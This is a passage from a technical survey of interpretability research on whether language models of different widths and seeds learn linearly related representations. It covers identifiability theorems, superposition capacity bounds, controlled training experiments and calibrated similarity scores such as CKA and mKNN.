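Bello and colleagues have to assume shared features, but *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) derives a linear map between models' representations using only their predictions. As in the work of Park and colleagues, the probability of a next word y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final hidden state and g(y) is the word's vector. Suppose a second model of the same width M, with vectors f′ and g′, gives every word the same probability as the first model does in every context.

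For any two words, such as "roi" and "king", the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both models. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, and taking the logarithm leaves

(g′(roi) − g′(king))·f′(x) = (g(roi) − g(king))·f(x).

This is one linear equation for the two states. With M such pairs of words, one can collect the differences between word vectors as the columns of two square matrices, L′ and L, and write all the equations together:

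L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x)

If both matrices are invertible, then

f′(x) = A f(x)  with  A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ.

The matrices contain only word vectors, so A is the same for every context. In effect, the log-odds between words serve as common coordinates, and each model's final state is an invertible linear function of them. This property is called linear identifiability.

The proof needs M linearly independent differences between word vectors, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least M + 1 words, and language models easily have enough. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a far smaller width. The proof assumes nothing about how either model computes its final state, so the two can differ in depth and architecture. It also doesn't assume the LRH.

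The theorem covers only the last layer, because earlier states affect the predictions through nonlinear functions. For example, a network could cube every entry of its state at layer 12 and take the cube roots at layer 13 before continuing as usual. Its predictions would be the same as without this change, but no affine map would connect the new states at layer 12 with the old ones.

Roeder and colleagues compared pretrained GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences. They scored how similar two models' hidden states were, with a score of 1 meaning that a linear map relates them perfectly. The average score was much higher at the last layer than at the three earlier layers tested. This is what one would expect from the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models because they differ in width and don't make identical predictions.

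*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to middle layers by assuming that the layers between the chosen state and the output roughly preserve small distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two optimal training runs then have nearly the same middle states, up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This condition is demanding because the square root is large even when L is small. It is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1.

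Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test but that several common training techniques push networks towards it. There is reason to doubt that it holds in language models. A middle layer may carry information that matters little for the next word, and later layers that discard this information shrink some distances almost to zero. The theorem also compares only states of equal width, so it doesn't relate a small model's states to a large one's.

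### Models of different width

Two models of different width can't make identical predictions if both use all of their dimensions. A model's predictions can be written as a table with a row for each context and a column for each word, whose entries are the log-odds of that word against a fixed reference word. Each entry is the product of a final state and a difference between word vectors. For a model of width M, the table has rank exactly M if the final states and the differences each span all M dimensions, which is how later papers state the diversity condition. A 2,304-wide and a 3,584-wide model that both satisfy this condition therefore have tables of different rank, so their predictions can't be identical and the theorem's premise fails.

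*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirements of diversity and equal width. It defines a model's effective complexity, roughly the number of dimensions of the final state that influence its predictions. Two models that make identical predictions must have equal effective complexity, so it can't exceed the smaller model's width. An invertible linear map then connects the parts of their final states that affect the predictions. The rest of the larger model's state can vary in any way, including nonlinearly.

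They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One example is a linear boundary that separates a model's states for English texts from its states for other texts, when each text ends with a question about its language. Two models with the same predictions can both have such a boundary even if no linear map relates their complete states.

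This is the closest identifiability theory comes to supporting a shared basis across sizes. But a larger model in a family normally predicts text better than a smaller one, so their predictions are not identical, and the theory supports a shared basis between them only if similar predictions are enough.

### Why similar predictions are not enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly the same predictions but final states that are far from linearly related. They compare predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure for predicted probabilities, which is closely related to the loss that language models minimise in training. For any limit on the KL divergence above zero, however small, such a pair of models exists.

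In two dimensions, their construction places the word vectors around a circle and each context's state near the vector of its most likely next word. The second model has the same words shuffled around the circle, with each group of contexts moved along with its word. Lengthening all the word vectors makes both models increasingly certain of the same next word, so their predictions converge, but the states don't move. For a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the word vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of the states never rose above 0.001 out of a maximum of 1.

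The neighbours of "roi" on the circle determine which unlikely words get slightly more probability than others. These differences barely affect the KL divergence when the probabilities are all tiny. But the identifiability proof relies on log-odds, and the log-odds between two very unlikely words can differ greatly between the models.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The final states had only two dimensions. Two training runs reached almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The linear similarity was 0.55. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The example therefore shows only that equally good models can have different representations, which is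 a weaker result than the theorem. Two dimensions also force the classes into a ring, where each has only two neighbours, while language models have many more dimensions.

Larger networks may avoid the worst cases. In synthetic tests by Nielsen and colleagues, networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar final states. Roeder and colleagues had found the same in image models when they increased the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192. Both experiments compared each network only with others of the same size, so they are evidence about pairs of large models, not about a small model paired with a large one.

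A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities. If the logits are close enough on average, the final states must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if every word has at least some minimum probability τ in every context. The squared distance between the logits is then at most

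(4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. It is that small only if both models assign equal probability to all tokens. In practice τ is far smaller and the factor far larger, and Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound gives no useful guarantee.

They also tested what this means for distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In their experiments with images, students that minimised the KL divergence preserved fewer of the teacher's linearly readable concepts than students that matched its logits. All of these results are about final layers of equal width. No current theorem shows that two language models of different sizes with similar performance must have an affine map between their middle layers, so only experiments can show whether one exists.

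### How many features fit

A small model may simply lack room for all the features of a large one. The width given earlier for storing m features with at most k active, which grows as k log(m/k), is enough only if the decoding may be nonlinear. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need much more. For features that are either present or absent, and up to constant factors, a width of

k² log m

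is enough, and no width below

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

will do. For a million features with a hundred active, these come to about 138,000 and 20,000. The unknown constants mean that one can't compare these numbers directly with the widths of real models. What matters is that the required width grows roughly with the square of k.

This is because superposition causes interference. With k features active, the errors in a probe's reading can add up, so the probe's overlap with each other feature direction must be smaller than about 1/k. Random directions in a space of width d typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d must be at least about k². The log m factor arises because the largest of many overlaps is larger than a typical one. The lower bound shows that no arrangement can do much better than a random one. Adding an offset and a standard activation function to the probe doesn't change this.

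These formulas allow a rough comparison between the two Gemma widths. For a fixed total number of features, the number that can be active at once and remain linearly readable grows roughly with the square root of the width, so the 2B model could handle about 80% as many as the 9B model. For a fixed number active at once, the total number of features grows exponentially with width. If the first formula were exact and the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions were just enough for a million features, the 2B model's 2,304 dimensions would be enough for only about 7,200.

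The exponential growth can also favour a shared basis. If the large model is well below its limit, the small one may have room for all of its features. Nobody knows how close real models are to their limits. The bounds also require the probes to work for every possible combination of k features, whereas a language model only has to handle the combinations that occur in text. So a small model might have to leave features out, but the theory doesn't show that it does. It might also store rare features nonlinearly, as the smallest GRUs did with their sequences, in which case an affine map could not recover them.

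Superposition can make one model's hidden states hard to predict from another's with an affine map, even if both models have the same features and activate them equally. Suppose a million features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each model assigns them its own random directions. Each entry of a hidden state is then a weighted sum of the million feature activations, with weights unrelated between the models. An affine map has to predict the large model's 3,584 entries from the small model's 2,304, so on average it can explain only 2,304 / 1,000,000 of their variance, or about 0.2%. Probes could still work well in both models if few enough features were active at once.

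The derivation by Bello and colleagues avoids this problem because the universal matrix W_U fixes how the features lie relative to one another before either model compresses them. Their hypothesis therefore requires the models to share the arrangement of the features as well as the features themselves. Real features are also correlated and differ greatly in variance, so a map could score well by predicting a few dominant ones. If a fitted map still works after a researcher has accounted for the dominant features, the two models probably place the same features close together.

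## Controlled experiments with repeated training runs

Published models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Their developers may have changed the depth, the learning rate or the amount of training text, and each model started from its own random weights. Researchers who train the networks themselves can change one of these at a time. The smallest change is to the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the training examples. If two networks of the same size learn different features because of their seeds, a similar difference between a small and a large network may not be due to size.

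### Changing only the seed

In *Convergent Learning*, Li and colleagues trained their image classifier four times on ImageNet. The four networks were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). To compare two networks, the researchers matched each unit in one with the unit in the same layer of the other whose activations correlated best with its own. They also fitted a linear map that predicts a layer of one network from the same layer of the other, and they varied the strength of a penalty that pushed the map to use few units.

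| Layer | Units with no match above 0.5 | Lowest error of the linear map | Error with the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.436 | 0.477 |

A unit in one network can lack a match in another even when both networks represent the same features. Suppose one network has two units whose activations, u and v, are uncorrelated and vary equally, while the other has the units (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. The two pairs span the same space with different axes, so adding and subtracting the second pair recovers u and v exactly, but no unit correlates above 0.71 with any unit in the other network. A unit that mixes five others equally has a correlation of only 0.45 with each, so it would count as unmatched in the table.

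Li and colleagues found signs that units in the first two layers of one network correspond to mixtures of a few units in another. A map that predicted each unit from an average of 4.7 units in the first layer, or 2.5 in the second, was only moderately less accurate than one that could use all the units in the layer. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them.

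There is little evidence either way for the later layers. The strongest penalty should push nearly all of the map's weights to zero, so the last column is roughly the error of predicting nothing. The best map removes about two thirds of that error in the first layer, a third in the second and a tenth in the fifth. The fitting may partly explain the smaller reductions in later layers. In every layer, a map with some penalty had a lower error than the map with none, which suggests that the unpenalised fit had not finished.

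Individual neurons recur even less often in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and searched for each neuron's best match anywhere in each of the other four. With so many candidates, some correlations will be high even if neurons match no better than random mixtures of neurons, so the researchers repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) met this threshold.

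The share was 4.2% in GPT2-small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. The two models have the same number of neurons, so size alone can't explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary.

The universal neurons are also unusual in that they are mostly inactive but occasionally respond strongly, and they usually have a clear meaning. For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds in medical texts. Matching neurons also tend to lie at similar depths, which supports Bello and colleagues' choice to pair layers by relative depth. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that such neurons appear early and that over 80% remain universal at later stages. Switching them off significantly raised the models' prediction error.

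These results weaken some of the single-neuron evidence about the effect of model size. The earlier study of seven Pythia models used one training run per size, so different random seeds, rather than model size, might explain why a few features had a corresponding neuron only at some sizes.

### One task, several solutions

On small arithmetic tasks, researchers can try to work out a network's entire algorithm and compare networks directly. In modular addition, sums wrap around as they do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that small transformers solve this with trigonometry. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method the Clock. On a 12-hour clock it has three steps:

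1. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos 30°a, sin 30°a). The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. It combines the two points into one at the sum of their angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here the sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos 30°(a + b − c), which is highest for c = 1.

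The second step requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that a version with constant attention had learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. It starts with the same circle but averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°, as does the average for every other pair that sums to 1. The network then has to double the angle of this line, which it can do using absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

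On a single circle, the Pizza cannot add opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their average is at the centre, which has no direction. Its score therefore contains an extra factor, |cos 15°(a − b)|, which is zero for such pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to identify the Pizza. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The full network avoids this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. With only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right.

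Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention from none to full, and the width from 32 to 512. Networks with strong attention learned the Clock and those with weak attention learned the Pizza, but wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. At some intermediate strengths, a narrow network therefore learns the Clock while a wide one learns the Pizza from the same data. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable but doing little for attention.

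The algorithm and the geometry can vary separately. If a Clock network and a Pizza network place the numbers on the same circle, an affine map can convert one network's input vectors into the other's, although the later computation is different. Two Clock networks may have input vectors that no affine map connects, even though they hold the same information and use the same algorithm. This is because a network can place consecutive numbers next to each other on the circle, or 3 or 17 steps apart. Modulo 59, there are 29 such arrangements, not counting mirror images. The coordinates of two different arrangements are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers, so the best affine map between them explains none of the variance. If each network used three arrangements chosen at random, two networks would have none in common 71% of the time.

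Networks also learn solutions other than the Clock and the Pizza. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for circular input vectors. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Some of the networks that did not meet the criterion placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variety is superficial. They say all these networks implement an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. For instance, a number below 15 can be recovered from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If they are right, the networks share an abstract algorithm, but that wouldn't help an affine map, which depends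 on the particular circles.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the comparison to group operations. A group is a set of operations that one can combine, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the result of doing both. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and selects the answer that matches the product. Mathematicians know all the basic sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the reorderings, called irreducible representations. The simplest is the sign representation, which records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The "standard" representation has 4 × 4 matrices and distinguishes all 120 reorderings. The Clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

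The researchers examined two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. All the networks fitted this description, but they varied in which representations they learned. Across 50 seeds on the reordering task, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Some networks learned other representations or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Their weak form requires only that networks draw their features from one family, even if they have few features in common.

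How well an affine map can predict one such network's vectors from another's depends on which representations each network learned. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the standard representation accounted for 93% of the variance in the input vectors and the sign representation for 7%. Different representations, like different circles, are uncorrelated over the whole group, so an affine map to this network from one that had learned the sign representation but not the standard one could explain at most 7% of the variance.

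Later work disputes the algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix products. It describes the network as counting cosets, which are sets such as "all reorderings that move the first object to third place". The more of these sets a candidate answer shares with the true answer, the higher its score. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but not how they combine, and its own explanation fails for some of the 100 networks it tested. So it is hard to establish the algorithm even for a tiny network whose every weight is visible. The coset study confirmed that the activations concentrate on particular representations, which is all the argument about affine maps needs.

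### Changing the width

The best evidence for agreement across widths comes from *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023). They trained image classifiers and transformers of different widths on the same data, mostly without repeating examples. They scaled the starting weights and learning rates using µP, a rule that keeps features changing during training however wide the network is. Under some other scaling rules, the features of very wide networks barely change.

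Above a certain width, the networks had almost the same loss throughout training and gave the correct answer similar scores on individual test examples. This width was about 128 for a simple image task (CIFAR-5m), about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Vyas and colleagues compared features using feature kernels. A feature kernel is a table of the inner products between the hidden states for every pair of inputs, so its size doesn't depend on the network's width. The kernels became more alike as the networks became wider. This is relevant to the linear representation hypothesis because if two networks have exactly the same kernel, a linear map that preserves lengths and angles converts the states of one into those of the other, even if their individual neurons don't match. In the theory that Vyas and colleagues tested,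 each neuron in a very wide layer is like an independent draw from a distribution that is the same in every network. Near-agreement between kernels is less conclusive, since many weak features can differ without changing the kernel much.

The agreement broke down on the harder tasks as training went on, first in the narrower networks. To check whether this was only noise from the random seeds, Vyas and colleagues averaged the predictions of many narrow networks. The average was better than one narrow network but worse than one wide network, so narrow networks have a systematic disadvantage beyond seed noise. Repeating the training data increased the differences on the training set. Both Gemma models from the earlier example are narrower than the width of 4,000 that Wikitext-103 required, and they were trained on far more text. The two models may also differ from each other in ways that these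 experiments held constant, such as depth.

Toy models of superposition suggest which features narrow networks miss, because the features in these models are known in advance. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues turns a list of feature activations x into the hidden state Wx and reconstructs the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network stores a feature only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added interference.

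The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The model can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both as 1 and −1, which works unless both are active at once. As Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature and how often the features were active, the best solution switched abruptly from ignoring the second feature to storing it. In a larger model with 400 equally important features, doubling the width doubled the number of features it stored.

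*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models of several widths on features with unequal frequencies. The models represented frequent features better, and most features were either almost fully stored or not stored at all. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, also changed how many features a model stored, so two models of equal width can store different numbers of features.

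Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the effect of width in more detail. Their toy model had 10,000 features, all equally important and equally frequent, with 50 active at a time on average. Narrow models split these identical features into two groups, one that they stored and one that they ignored. The stored group grew with the width until, at a critical width, it included everything. For n features with E active on average, the critical width grows roughly as

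E log(n/E)

which is about 265 in this case, before a constant factor. This is the same formula as in the classical result on storing sparse features. When some features are more frequent than others, the critical width is larger, and the model stores the frequent ones first.

Since the features in the uniform case are identical, chance alone determines which ones a narrow model stores. Two narrow models that each store 40% of the features, chosen independently, would share only 40% of their stored features. If some features were more frequent than others, both models would mostly store the frequent ones, and a wide model would store those and more. An affine map would then work better from wide to narrow than from narrow to wide. This second case seems closer to language, where some words and facts are far more common than others.

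Recent studies of language models have varied size and seed together, but they compare predictions rather than features. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measured how much next-token predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. The predictions grow apart early in training. Those of the larger models later become more similar again, but those of the smallest models never do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models went through the same phases, in which their predictions came to resemble the statistics of increasingly long word sequences. Word frequency, these sequence statistics, and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context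 explained up to 98% of the variance in predictions.

A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same text, using several random seeds for each size. If features differed more between a small and a large model than between two small ones, size would be the likely cause. PolyPythias, a public set of fifty language-model training runs, could supply the models.

### From small tasks to language models

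Modular addition probably exaggerates how arbitrary features are. Multiplying every number by 17 turns one correct sum modulo 59 into another, so all 29 circular arrangements fit the data equally well. Language has no such symmetry, since a model can't swap French for Korean and predict English web pages equally well. The reordering task is less symmetric than modular addition, and training runs with different seeds learned some of its representations more often than others. Othello, the easy case for universality, has the opposite bias and makes features look less arbitrary than they are.

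The toy models of superposition also simplify a great deal. The researchers choose the features, usually make them independent and train the network to reconstruct all of them, whereas a feature is useful to a language model only if it helps with prediction. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

A network can also learn the arithmetic tasks completely. If it already adds every pair of numbers correctly, a wider network may represent the numbers differently but has no new ones to represent. A larger language model, by contrast, learns additional features from the same text.

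## Similarity scores between trained models

Few researchers can afford to train large language models at several widths and from several seeds, but they can run published models on the same inputs and compute a similarity score, a single number for how alike two sets of hidden states are. Because a score takes little compute, researchers can calculate it for hundreds of pairs of models, and they use it to look for trends with size. It doesn't provide a map for carrying a steering vector from one model to another. Judging a trend requires knowing which differences the score ignores and what score two unrelated models would get.

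### Three measures

Suppose two models read the same n inputs. Let X be the table of the first model's hidden states, with one row per input and d₁ columns, and let Y be the corresponding table for the second model, with d₂ columns. We then subtract each table's average row from all of its rows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives formulas for many ways to compare the two tables, three of which matter most here.

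Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the singular values of

Σ_XX^{-1/2} Σ_XY Σ_YY^{-1/2}

where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the two models' states and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. SVCCA first uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the directions along which each model's states vary most. It then applies CCA to what remains and averages the r correlations:

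SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r

Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change of coordinates in either model. SVCCA does so only for changes within the directions it keeps, because stretching an axis can alter which directions it keeps. Researchers also use SVCCA to choose which layers of two models to pair.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

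where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It compares the models' feature kernels, the tables of inner products that Vyas and colleagues used to compare networks of different widths. CKA ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but no other linear changes. Suppose two models both represent French and past tense and nothing else. In the first model the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the second model stores French three times as strongly. An exact linear map connects the models and every canonical correlation is 1, but the CKA is only 10/(√2 × √82), or about 0.78.

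The third measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), uses only the identity of each input's neighbours. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs whose states are closest to that of input i in the first model, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second model, then

mKNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A similarity score that compares nearest neighbours stays the same under any change, even a nonlinear one, that preserves each text's set of neighbours. But stretching a model's representations threefold along the axis for how French a text is can lower the score, because texts that differ slightly on that axis move apart and may stop being neighbours.

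### What unrelated models score

One might expect two unrelated models to have a CKA near zero. A rough calculation from the definition (not a published formula) shows otherwise. Fill both tables with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each of the d₁d₂ entries of XᵀY is then a sum of n random products, and its square is about n on average, so the numerator is about n·d₁·d₂. In XᵀX, the d₁ diagonal entries are about n each and the squares of the others are about n, so ‖XᵀX‖² is about n·d₁·(n + d₁). Putting these together gives

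CKA ≈ √( d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)) )

| Width of both models | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

A rise in CKA from 0.5 to 0.8 as models get wider, measured on 1,024 inputs, might therefore not be evidence that wider models learn more similar features. When n is much larger than the widths, the formula reduces to √(d₁d₂)/n, which agrees with the growth rate Gröger and colleagues derive.

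Hidden states in real models are less extreme, because a few directions carry much of the variance. The same formula holds approximately if one replaces each width with an effective number of dimensions. This number is the square of the summed variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. With 50 effective dimensions in each model and 1,024 inputs, the chance CKA would be only about 0.05. Still, in two families of image models, Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level on 1,024 images rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (r = 0.88).

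Width also inflates the CKA of models that really are similar. If the models in the random example shared a signal that would give a CKA of 0.2 with unlimited inputs, their CKA with 1,024 inputs would be about 0.60 at width 1,024 and about 0.84 at width 4,096, although their true similarity is the same at both widths.

The other two measures, SVCCA and mKNN, are less sensitive to width. Plain CCA gives high correlations between unrelated states when the widths approach the number of inputs, but SVCCA largely avoids this by keeping a small, fixed number of directions. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 with k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs.

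Depth causes a separate problem for all these measures. Since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, researchers often score every pair of layers and report the highest result. A 24-layer image model and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs, while the same image model and an 80-layer language model have 1,920. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so deeper models can seem more similar just because they have more pairs.

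### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim based on such scores in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as neural networks see only images and texts. The hypothesis is much broader than the LRT hypothesis, which covers only models with the same tokenizer and training data. It is also less specific about what convergence means. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that it requires representations to agree only up to some transformation, which can be defined precisely in various ways.

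Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models, using mKNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many of 19 standard image tasks each could solve. The models that solved the most tasks were also the most similar to one another. This links similarity to competence but is little evidence about size, because 49 of the 78 models had the same small architecture and differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic.

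Their main experiment compared language models with image models. The two kinds of model take different inputs, so the researchers used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and treated each image and its caption as the same input. For the language models (from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families), they averaged the hidden states over all tokens in the caption. They then computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the image models. The overlap was also greater for more capable image models.

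The highest score was 0.16, so even at the best pair of layers the two models shared an average of only 1.6 of 10 neighbours. That is far above the chance level of 0.01 and far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or reflects major differences. More detailed captions gave higher scores, so part of the gap may arise because captions omit much of what is in an image. The researchers found no strong alignment when they used the state at the caption's last token instead of the average.

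"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three explanations for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks are biased toward simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. These explanations support the claim that large models will resemble each other, but they give no reason to expect a small model to resemble a large one.

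Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be complete. A network observes a sequence of events and learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. If it learns this perfectly, its states f satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ) + constant

so the inner product of two states measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and for captions. A network trained on either would then have the same feature kernel, apart from the constant. Subtracting the average state removes the constant.

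A linear map connects any two networks with equal kernels, so in this world the Platonic hypothesis would guarantee the kind of map the LRT hypothesis predicts. But the argument requires images and captions to contain the same information, and the network to have enough dimensions to represent the kernel exactly. A narrow network could only approximate the kernel, and the argument doesn't determine which parts the network would lose.

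### Calibrating the scores

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and image models with a correction for width and depth. They used the same 1,024 images and captions, with 12 language models and 17 image models, which gave 204 pairs. The widths ranged from about 190 to 8,192. For each pair of models, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. This is the observed score.
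2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is next to a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute the scores for all pairs of layers again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times with new shuffles.
5. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled scores and find the threshold τ that is 95% of the way up the list. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores.
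6. The calibrated score is (observed − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ.

Shuffling breaks the pairing between images and captions but leaves each model's states unchanged. The shuffled scores therefore show what models with these widths, depths and states would score by chance, without any assumption that the states are normally distributed. Step 3 has to repeat the search for the best layers because, in tests on random data, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still favoured deeper models.

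The division in step 6 is needed because the higher the chance similarity, the less a real signal can raise the score. In the example with a true CKA of 0.2, the raw scores were 0.60 and 0.84 and the chance levels were 0.50 and 0.80. Subtracting the chance levels alone gives 0.10 and 0.04. Dividing these by the most each score could rise above chance, 0.50 and 0.20, gives 0.2 in both cases.

The table shows the correlation across pairs between each score and the language models' performance before and after calibration. Unbiased CKA is a version of CKA that corrects for the average similarity expected by chance. The Procrustes score measures how well a rotation or reflection can align one set of states with the other. Its correlations come from a subset of 48 pairs.

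| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three scores are global, meaning they depend on the relations between all inputs, near or far. Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears after calibration, while local convergence remains. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since two models with the same global geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but not the other way round.

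All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both global and local measures, so global similarity remains even if its trend with capability disappears. It is unclear whether the trend disappears entirely, because a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero and two versions of CKA that should measure nearly the same thing give different results. With only 12 language models, a moderate trend is also hard to distinguish from none.

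The original paper's main result used mKNN and is almost unchanged after calibration. Huh and colleagues chose mKNN partly because CKA showed only "a very weak trend", which they reported in an appendix. They argued that a good measure needn't capture the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They don't appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis.

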